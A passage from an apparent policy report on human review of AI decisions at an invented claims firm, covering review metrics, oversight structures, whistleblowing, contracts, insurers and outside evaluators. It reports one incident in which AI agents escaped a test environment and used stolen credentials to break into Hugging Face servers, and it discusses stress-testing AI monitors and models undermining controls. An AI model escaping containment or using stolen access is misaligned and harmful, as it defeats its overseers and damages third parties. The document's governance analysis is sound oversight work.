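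Appeals also undercount the errors that review misses. At 4.3 minutes per file, review misses about 68 wrong refusals each month. If 5% of those claimants appeal, as Cigna expected for its own denials, and all of them win, the firm will see three or four successful appeals a month, compared with about eight if it had no review. The firm should track successful appeals, but the figures will arrive months late and won't include claimants who were wrongly paid.

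A firm can measure time per case immediately, and a very short time can show that a review didn't happen. Nobody can read a policy, a claim form and a fire report in ten seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that one did, since the reviewer may have been on the phone with the file open. The firm should record how long the reviewer actively worked on the file, not how long the customer waited. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours while radiologists' monthly caseloads nearly doubled. Those hours include waiting, so they can't show whether radiologists spent less time looking at each scan.

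Activity logs need the same caution. The hospital's software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who rarely did this and those who did it most often both agreed with 81% of the flagged clots, compared with 91% for those in the middle. The researchers suggest that the low-activity group was bypassing the tool and the high-activity group was checking it closely. A manager who saw only the agreement rates could not tell these two groups apart.

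### A one-page monthly report

The claims desk can put the results on one page. In this invented month, reviewers handled 20,000 decisions.

| Measure | This month | Act if | Action |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Files marked "not checked" or approved in under 30 seconds | 300 | Over 400 | Add reviewers or formally drop the least harmful files from review |
| Seeded errors caught | 55 of 95 | 45 or fewer | Sort the misses by type, shift and AI version |
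| Objections that the second reviewer rejected | 390 | Under 195 or over 780 | Compare with the seeded catch rate |
| Errors in audited approvals | 3 of 300 | 6 in a month or 13 in three | Reopen similar files and seed that kind of error |
| Successful appeals against refusals | 3 | 8 or more | Recheck refusals made for the same reason |
| Seeded errors that reached a customer | 0 | 1 | Correct the harm and stop seeding until the block works |

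The limits for unchecked files and rejected objections are matters of judgement, but the seeding limit is based on probability. A team whose true catch rate is 58% would catch 45 or fewer seeded errors in only about one month in 40, while a team whose rate had fallen to 40% would catch that few in about 94% of months.

The audit limits distinguish less clearly between normal review and reviewers who have stopped reading. Audits would reach the limit of six errors in 300 by chance in about 5% of normal months, but in only 55% of months if reviewers had stopped reading. A three-month limit of 13 errors in 900 would give about the same share of false alarms and detect that reviewers had stopped reading about 90% of the time.

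The firm should set these limits and decide which old files to reopen before it sees the first results, because a manager could otherwise dismiss a bad result as an unusual month. If the catch rate falls from 58% to 40%, about 72 more errors go uncaught in a month. Retraining the reviewers won't correct those decisions, so the firm should recheck the AI decisions that reviewers approved since the last normal result, starting with refusals and large payments.

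## Placing responsibility for oversight inside the organisation

When the monthly report shows that reviewers are catching fewer errors, someone has to order a recheck of old decisions, find the extra hours and perhaps stop the AI from refusing claims for a week. The claims manager has reasons to delay all of this. The firm therefore needs to decide in advance who must act, who pays and who can overrule them.

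### Five structures

Firms usually choose from five structures or combine several. This is how each could work at the claims desk.

| Structure | Who appoints it | Who funds it | What it can stop | Who can overrule it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner of the AI system | Chief executive | Operations budget | The system, or any kind of decision it makes | Chief executive | Signed entry in a register of AI systems |
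| Risk function | Chief executive, with the board's consent | Central budget | Automated decisions, when results cross a set limit | Chief executive, in writing | Log of every stop and restart |
| Internal audit | Board committee | Budget set by that committee | Nothing directly | Managers can reject its advice but can't change its findings | Audit report with managers' replies |
| AI review board | Chief executive | Central budget | New systems and major changes, before launch | Chief executive, in writing | Minutes with votes and conditions |
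| Board committee | Board of directors | Company funds | Anything, through the chief executive | Full board | Minutes |

A named owner is the cheapest option and can act fastest. The owner should be senior enough to bear both the cost of review and the cost of errors. At the claims desk, that is the operations director, who runs both claims and complaints, rather than the claims manager. But an owner also wants the system to succeed, so someone else has to check their work.

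Internal audit deliberately has no power to stop anything, because auditors who approved a launch would later have to audit their own decision. A review board sees a system when it is new or about to change, but knows little about its day-to-day operation. Directors on a board committee have only a few hours a year for the subject, but they can protect the head of risk from a chief executive who no longer wants to hear bad news.

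### The three lines model at the claims desk

The "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes, combines several of these structures. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to organisations that provide AI. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system. The second is a risk management department that acts as a check on the first. The third is internal audit, which independently examines the other two.

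At the claims desk, the first line includes the operations director, the team that runs the AI, the claims manager and the reviewers. The reviewers belong there because their check is part of deciding a claim, but they report to a review manager under the operations director, not to the claims manager.

The second line plants the seeded errors, audits approved decisions, holds the monthly conversations with reviewers and writes the monthly report. Based on the earlier figures, this takes about 91 hours a month, or most of one person's time. The second line could also monitor whether frontline operators and developers are communicating with each other, a task Gaube and colleagues suggest for a compliance officer.

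Twice a year, internal audit (the third line) checks whether the risk function's (the second line's) numbers are right. An internal auditor could rework 50 of the files that the risk function audited, and find out whether anyone had told the reviewers in advance which files were planted as tests.

Suppose the AI misapplies a wear-and-tear exclusion to three storm claims, and a reviewer puts all refusals under that clause on hold. The operations director tells the AI team to look for the cause that day. The risk function searches the past month for similar refusals and confirms that the fix works before the AI may use the clause again. At its next visit, internal audit checks that the earlier claimants were paid.

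*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) argues that the model could help AI companies find risks that nobody covers and help directors supervise management. The evidence comes mostly from outside AI. One study the paper cites found that Australian and New Zealand organisations with internal audit were more likely to detect and report fraud by staff, and that those that outsourced all of it were less likely to do so than those that kept some in-house. Organisations that invest in audit may differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that the auditors caused the difference.

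The main warning comes from banking, where a UK parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. A claims firm could easily repeat the mistake by making a junior analyst its second line. The head of risk needs to be about as senior as the operations director, and someone other than the operations director should set the head of risk's pay.

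### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI ethics. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met. No decision at Google depended on the council, so closing it did the company little harm beyond embarrassment.

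The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, achieved more. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In May 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project, so the board did affect the outcome, though mostly through the resignations.

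Axon later set up a different advisory council. In December 2025, Axon began testing facial recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. The company may have had good reasons to think the technology had improved since 2019. Either way, the old board's advice had constrained the company only as long as management agreed with it.

### The standing structures at Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft's process for "sensitive uses" of AI dates from 2019 and is part of how it releases products. A team must submit its project if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A claims AI would probably meet the first test. Some uses are "restricted", and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that deployments of outside AI applications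 in those categories can't go ahead.

The Office of Responsible AI runs these reviews. The company's president and its chief technology officer jointly lead a council of corporate vice-presidents that sits above the office and holds oversight meetings every quarter. A committee of the board of directors also hears regularly from the people in charge. The review team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026.

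IBM created its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and later renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. According to IBM (2024), trained employees called focal points assess proposed uses in their own business units and refer difficult ones to the board. They consider the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it to cause harm. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board and, according to IBM's summary of the framework, helps set the company's tolerance for risk. A project office prepares the agendas and keeps the board informed.

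Both companies gave the work to paid staff, wrote down what triggers a review and put senior executives in charge. Product teams also need a decision from the reviewers before they can proceed. Google's council and Axon's board had none of these features, though Axon's board had some access to the chief executive.

Microsoft's own history supports the importance of that last difference. A team that gives good advice is easier to cut than one that must approve a product before it launches. In March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer, the company laid off its entire ethics and society team, which helped designers apply its AI principles to products. It kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and runs the reviews.

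However, a board's survival is weak evidence of its quality, because a board that never obstructs anyone may last for decades. The descriptions also come from the companies themselves.

### Meta's move to automated review

A company can also keep its review process before launch but remove people from it. For years, teams at Meta had to get approval from human reviewers before releasing new features or changes to algorithms on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The reviewers considered privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents, the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

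Heise's *Internal documents* explains that under Meta's new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and gets an "instant decision" from an AI system that lists the risks and what the team must do before launch. Meta says that it is automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people still handle novel and complex issues. But the documents that NPR saw show that the company was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that Meta would be less likely to prevent harm from product changes before it happened. Business Insider reported that Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025 and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual review.

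Sending low-risk changes through a faster route is sensible, and the claims desk does the same with small payments. Microsoft now uses a short questionnaire too. Its answers automatically determine which requirements apply, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure the result fits the product. The weak point at either company is the product team's own answers, because if a team wrongly describes a change as routine, nobody may look at it again. A firm that uses this shortcut should have the risk function redo a random sample of the questionnaires.

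Meta's case also shows that a general duty to review may do little to protect human review. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta has to review products for privacy because of an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in force since 2012. The agreement did not stop the company from planning to hand most of that work to software. Heise reports an exception for the European Union, where the legal requirements are stricter. A firm that wants a person to make a decision has to state that explicitly in its own rules.

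### Hospitals that test AI on their own patients

Hospitals often buy predictive models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and for many of these models no regulator checks that they work at a particular hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model from the records company Epic on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic disputed the findings but later overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

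Many hospitals don't test their predictive models locally. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on local data and only 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to larger systems were more likely to run these checks. Federal figures for 2024 were higher, at roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and a hospital could answer yes after a very modest test.

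The pattern by wealth suggests that many hospitals lack the money or expertise, and a new committee wouldn't supply either. A claims firm that buys its AI is in a similar position. The AI's named owner should have a budget to test the product on a few hundred of the firm's own closed claims before the product decides any live ones, and the risk function should choose the test claims.

### How staff can object safely

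Reviewers often see a problem before anyone else, but raising it may threaten a launch date or a manager's bonus. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct or serious danger. Where no law requires review, a reviewer who complains that colleagues approve the AI's refusals without reading them may not be reporting anything illegal, so their protection depends largely on the firm's own promises. Microsoft, for example, changed its whistleblower policy in the past year to cover concerns about AI.

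A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when the rules are unclear or staff and management disagree about them. In July 2026 a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

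ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. Korbak said the stated reason was the way he communicated with METR, and that doing so was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

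Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that they followed the norms of the time. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for that access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. They also deny leaking to the press, and say nobody ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a memo to the board.

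More details emerged when twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside AI safety researcher. This could be a sign of concealment or an ordinary privacy setting.

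The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including someone who works on safety, and OpenAI may know things it can't publish. But even if its findings are correct, colleagues who don't know what was allowed may now keep quiet. The researchers report this fear and ask OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

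The lawmakers' letter describes another failure that may matter more for an ordinary firm. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers write that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If so, the employees could object, but the executives who answered them also cared about the shipping date.

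A claims firm can avoid some of these problems with a few rules that it writes before anyone needs them:

- A reviewer can object to the head of risk or to a member of the board committee, without telling the claims manager first.
- Whoever answers the objection must not be responsible for the budget or deadline it threatens, and must reply in writing within ten working days.
- A one-page list names the outsiders with whom staff may discuss the AI, the channels they may use and the information they must remove. Claimants' medical and bank details always stay inside.
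- If the firm wants to discipline someone who objected in the past year, it must tell them the full allegation and hear their reply. A director who wasn't involved must then agree.

Under the last rule, the firm can still discipline anyone. The rule takes a director a few hours and gives the remaining staff reason to believe that the firm disciplined their colleague for the stated offence.

### Whether committees change decisions

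Critics of review boards say the boards add delay and paperwork while the company does what it had already planned. Counting meetings or cases doesn't show whether the critics are right. Microsoft's account of the 450 sensitive-use reviews breaks them down by technology and industry but not by outcome. Approvals wouldn't settle the question either. If a board approves everything, it may be useless, or product teams may be fixing their plans because they know the board will read them.

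Launches that a company stopped or altered are better evidence. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, Microsoft says it declined to build or deploy some applications after review. In 2022 the company withdrew features from its face-analysis service that guessed people's emotions, age and gender, because they didn't fit its own AI standard. This was a sacrifice that customers could see. Its recent examples are harder to judge. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails, went through a sensitive-use review and asks for approval before sending anything the user hasn't already authorised, but its designers might have added the approval step without a review.

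The claims desk can collect stronger evidence with little effort. Before each meeting of the review board, the operations director writes down what they would do if the board didn't exist, and afterwards the secretary records what the board decided. If the two match every time for a year, the board is probably adding little, unless teams can point to changes they made while preparing for it. Internal audit can also submit one proposal a year with a known flaw, such as a test that left out refusals, and see whether anyone notices. The members should know that this will happen at some point.

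The critics are right to worry about delay, which can lose far more time than the meetings take. If five people each spend four hours on a proposal, the review takes 1,200 minutes, as much time as two escaped errors lose. Suppose the proposal is to adopt a new version of the AI that would make 15 errors a day instead of 20. With the same 4.3-minute checks, each day of waiting loses about 1,300 minutes, so waiting ten working days for a monthly meeting loses about 13,000.

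The firm and its claimants would lose even more time, about 52,000 minutes, if a bad version made 30 errors a day and ran for 20 working days before anyone noticed. A board that spots every bad version and decides within three days is worth having if more than about one proposal in 11 is that bad. If proposals wait ten days, more than one in five would have to be that bad. The board should therefore meet when it has something to decide, and skip small changes that the firm can reverse within the hour.

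### A one-page charter for the claims desk

The firm could adopt the following text, with names in place of job titles.

*Human review of AI claim decisions*

1. This charter covers all 1,000 decisions that the AI makes each day, including those that no person reads. Its purpose is to reduce wrongful refusals and wrong payments.

2. The operations director owns the AI and answers for its errors. The chief executive appoints the owner and a deputy. If both posts are empty, the AI may recommend refusals but not issue them.

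3. Reviewers report to the review manager, who reports to the operations director. The claims manager does not set their pace, pay or appraisals.

4. The head of risk seeds errors, audits approvals and writes the monthly report. The money comes from the central budget. Nobody may cut it during the year without the consent of the board's risk committee.

5. Any reviewer may stop a refusal or hold all refusals under one policy clause. The head of risk may suspend any kind of automated decision when the monthly report crosses a limit. People decide the affected claims in the meantime.

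6. The operations director may lift a reviewer's hold on a clause only if the head of risk agrees. Only the chief executive may overrule the head of risk, in writing, with reasons, for at most ten working days. The committee receives a copy within one working day.

7. A new AI system or major change needs the approval of the review board: the operations director, the head of risk, a reviewer, a complaints manager and a lawyer. They decide by majority within three working days, after a test on the firm's own closed claims. A majority that doesn't include the head of risk counts as a refusal.

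8. Staff may object to the head of risk or to any committee member, and receive a written answer within ten working days from someone whose budget or deadline is not at stake. The firm does not punish overrides or objections made in good faith. A director who was not involved must approve any discipline of a person who objected in the past year.

9. Internal audit checks the risk function's figures twice a year and reports directly to the committee, which appoints the head of audit.

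10. The review manager logs every hold, and the head of risk logs every suspension, overruling, objection and answer. Reviewers can read the log, with names removed where someone asked for confidentiality.

11. The committee reads the monthly reports and the log every quarter. Only the committee may change this charter, and it tells all reviewers what it changed and why.

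## Using contracts, insurers and outside evaluators in place of a regulator

The last clause of the charter lets a committee of the board rewrite every other clause, and the committee may well want to. If the firm bears only 40% of the loss from errors, dropping review saves it about 1,640 minutes a day, or roughly 6,000 hours over a working year. A promise to outsiders protects the review only if the firm would lose more by breaking the promise than it would save by dropping review.

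Six kinds of promise can raise the cost.

| Arrangement | Who checks | What they see | After a breach | How the firm can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer contract | The customer or its auditor | The files and records that the contract covers | Payments or cancellation | Negotiate the clause away at renewal |
| Collective agreement | Staff and their union | The daily work | A grievance, then arbitration | Bargain for a weaker clause next time |
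| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the firm pays | Procedures, records and interviews | Corrections, or loss of the certificate | Narrow the scope or let the certificate lapse |
| Insurance | The underwriter, and an investigator after a loss | The application, sometimes test results | A higher premium or an unpaid claim | Buy a policy with no condition on review |
| Published commitment | Anyone | What the firm publishes | Bad press, sometimes a consumer law case | Announce a new policy |
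| Outside evaluator | Specialists | What the firm agrees to show | A critical report | Redact, restrict access or end the agreement |

### Customer contracts with audit rights

Large customers can negotiate contract terms, though individual claimants rarely can. Public bodies in the EU that buy AI can start from model contract clauses, revised in 2025, that cover human oversight and the buyer's right to audit.

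An audit right may have little effect if the auditor sees only a small sample. Suppose all the claims desk's work comes from one large customer, whose auditor checks 300 approved decisions a month, about 1.5% of the total. For each wrong decision the auditor finds, the firm pays the customer the value of 360 minutes, which is the part of the loss that now falls on others. Even an auditor who misses nothing in the sample will see only about one escaped error in 66, so the payment raises the firm's average loss per escaped error by only five and a half minutes, from 240 to about 245.5. That loss must exceed 260 minutes before any checking is worthwhile for the firm, so its best choice is still not to review.

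The customer can solve this by charging for the estimated total. If the auditor finds three wrong approvals in 300 files, the customer estimates that there were about 200 that month and charges for all of them. The firm then bears the full 600 minutes per error on average, so its own best choice is to spend 4.3 minutes checking each file. The two sides should settle the bill once a year, because even with careful reviewers, the auditor would find no errors in about one month in 13. Over a year, the auditor would find about 31, and chance would usually move the bill by no more than about 35%.

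The contract could include this clause:

> A trained person reads the original documents before the firm refuses a claim. Each quarter, reviewers catch at least half of the errors planted to test them. The customer's auditor chooses 300 approved decisions a month at random and sees the complete files. Once a year, the firm pays for the estimated number of wrong approvals. If the firm falls short of the catch rate two quarters in a row, the customer may cancel without a fee.

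With 95 seeded errors a month, a team that catches 58% of them on average would catch less than half in fewer than 1 in 200 quarters, so the firm is unlikely to lose the contract through bad luck.

However, the customer's interests may differ from the claimants'. An employer that pays its staff's claims out of its own funds saves money when the AI wrongly refuses one, so it might trade the clause for a lower price. The firm can guard against this by also promising claimants directly that a person will decide, as Cigna's health plans did.

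### Collective agreements with staff

A union can monitor human review from inside the organisation. The PEN Guild represents about 260 journalists at Politico and E&E News. According to CWA, its parent union, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken two parts of its contract with the guild. One required 60 days' notice of new AI tools so that the union could bargain over them. The other required human oversight when new technology performs tasks.

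NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) identifies the two tools as one that produced live summaries during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and one that built reports for subscribers to Politico's professional service. The union filed its grievances in August 2024 and won the ruling on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild announced that Politico later agreed to shut both tools down. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* says that the automation mixed up politicians and that editors didn't competently review its errors. These accounts come from the unions and a sympathetic critic, but it is clear that a private contract required human oversight and that an employer that ignored it had to withdraw its products.

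The ruling still took 15 months. The claims desk's reviewers could negotiate a quicker remedy, such as a minimum number of minutes per file, with any files they don't have time for automatically going out as "not checked". They would know the same day if a manager broke the rule. But a union also wants to protect its members' jobs and may defend a review that has stopped finding errors, so the agreement should protect the time per file and the right to object without fixing the number of reviewers.

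### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An outside body certifies a firm by examining its procedures and records and interviewing staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. If the auditors find that the firm isn't meeting the standard, it must correct the problem or risk losing the certificate.

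The standard's guidance on responsible use suggests having human reviewers check an AI system's outputs, with authority to override its decisions. But this is only guidance, and the firm decides what to measure and which parts of the business the certificate covers. It can also leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission in writing. A firm could write a procedure requiring someone to sign every refusal, then pass the audit by showing a complete set of signatures, even if each one took a second.

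Certification is more useful if the firm first writes its own strict rules. If its procedures require 95 seeded errors a month and a recheck of old files when reviewers catch 45 or fewer, the auditor can ask for the results and for proof of any required recheck. A customer should ask to see those procedures along with the certificate.

### What insurers have done about AI

In 2025 and 2026, some insurers withdrew from AI risk while others began to sell cover for it. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. One Berkley exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, also prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability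 policies, available from January 2026. Verisk's exclusions might not apply to a claims model that only scores files, but they might apply to one that writes the refusal letters.

Insurers can absorb a large loss at one firm more easily than the same loss at thousands of firms that all use the same faulty model. Human review at each firm could stop the model's fault from causing losses at all of them, but only if the reviewers don't all defer to the model.

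Some specialist firms, by contrast, began offering AI insurance. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays for some losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, published a standard called AIUC-1 to go with its insurance. One of the standard's controls calls for a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, but this doesn't show whether the reviewer finds any errors.

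Insurance can weaken review as well as support it. Suppose the full loss from each escaped error falls on the claims firm, but an insurer repays half, whatever the reviewers do. The firm's best choice is then the superficial 45-second check again. A policy that excludes these errors leaves the whole loss with the firm, so it may do more for review than a generous policy. The insurer can avoid weakening review by tying the premium to the measured catch rate and checking the sampling audit's results before each renewal.

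### Liability after the harm

A court can make a firm pay for a wrong decision even if no law required anyone to review it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

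Nobody inspects the firm's review until someone has suffered a loss, noticed the error and decided to sue. Even then, the case may concern only one answer or one claim. Suppose one in 200 people affected by an error that gets past review at the claims desk takes the firm to court and wins. Each lost case would have to cost the firm the equivalent of 72,000 minutes, or 1,200 hours, to add the missing 360 minutes to the average cost of an error. That is far more than a dispute over C$812 would cost it.

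A class action can come closer, because it applies one result to everyone affected, much as the customer's auditor extrapolates from a sample. It can also force a company to hand over internal documents. But it is slow, so a claims manager who expects to change jobs in two years has little to fear from it. The Cigna case, for example, is due to reach trial more than four years after the patients sued.

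### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have given outsiders access before any harm leads to a court case. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include reporting incidents and checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

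Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun working with internal access. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

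The first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had kept the right to disclose them.

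Private access still gave the public some information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction that outsiders could not have made from the public version alone.

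OpenAI set narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

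Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

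OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the company has not delivered it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

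Some critics doubt that outside evaluators can take a regulator's place. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed the ties itself. It says on its website that it relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it model access and free usage. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer, because even a good conflict-of-interest policy can't stop a company from ending the arrangement.

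### What a claims firm can borrow

These evaluators mostly study models and training. None of the published plans includes checking whether a person properly reviews a decision about a customer. The closest parallel is METR's work on OpenAI's monitors, the systems that watch its AI for bad behaviour. METR has already stress-tested them, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another round. Stress-testing a monitor is much like seeding an error at the claims desk, because both test whether a check catches what it should. Apollo will also examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, which matters to anyone who relies on reading that reasoning.

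In one respect, a claims firm is easier to evaluate than an AI laboratory. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because they don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. A claims firm can state what share of planted errors its reviewers catch, and an outsider can check this by planting 95 errors, counting the catches and comparing the result with last year's.

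The firm could bring in two evaluators for a week, twice a year. At 6.5 productive hours a day, that takes 130 hours, about as many as the review saves the firm and claimants combined in three working days. The agreement should let the evaluators choose files at random, speak to any reviewer without telling a manager and publish a list of everything the firm refused to show them. It should require redaction of claimants' details but not of error rates. The board committee should hire the evaluators on a three-year contract and pay for each year in advance, so that the operations director can't dismiss them after a bad report.

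### How long published promises last

The best-known test of a voluntary safety promise also comes from Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy linked levels of AI capability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The promise was specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach.

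On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed a unilateral commitment from its AI safety policy. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

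Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. That last conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on regular risk reports and outside review, and METR could compare the private and public claims only because a report existed. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some training to improve safety, but slowing down at its own discretion doesn't bind a company to anything. Anthropic also lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026, so anyone who relies on it has to keep checking which version applies.

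*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025), a broader study, found similarly mixed results. It scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight promises made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published.

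The claims firm's promise would face the same pressure from competitors, because a rival that doesn't review saves the 1,640 minutes a day. The firm can prepare by publishing, along with the promise, the conditions under which it would stop reviewing. For example, it could commit to reviewing every refusal until 352 carefully checked refusals in a row contain no AI error. It could also commit to giving 90 days' notice, with the latest error rates, before stopping for any other reason. Openly announcing a change of policy usually wouldn't expose the firm to a consumer protection claim, as publishing a false figure could, but the notice would give customers time to renegotiate or leave.

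### What a regulator would add

A regulator can demand evidence that the firm would rather not show. METR depends on Anthropic for access and needs its permission to publish sensitive details, whereas a bank supervisor can inspect a bank without its consent and order changes. An inspector with those powers could take the claims desk's complete log, choose which files to examine and question reviewers, even if the board had just cancelled its contract with the evaluators.

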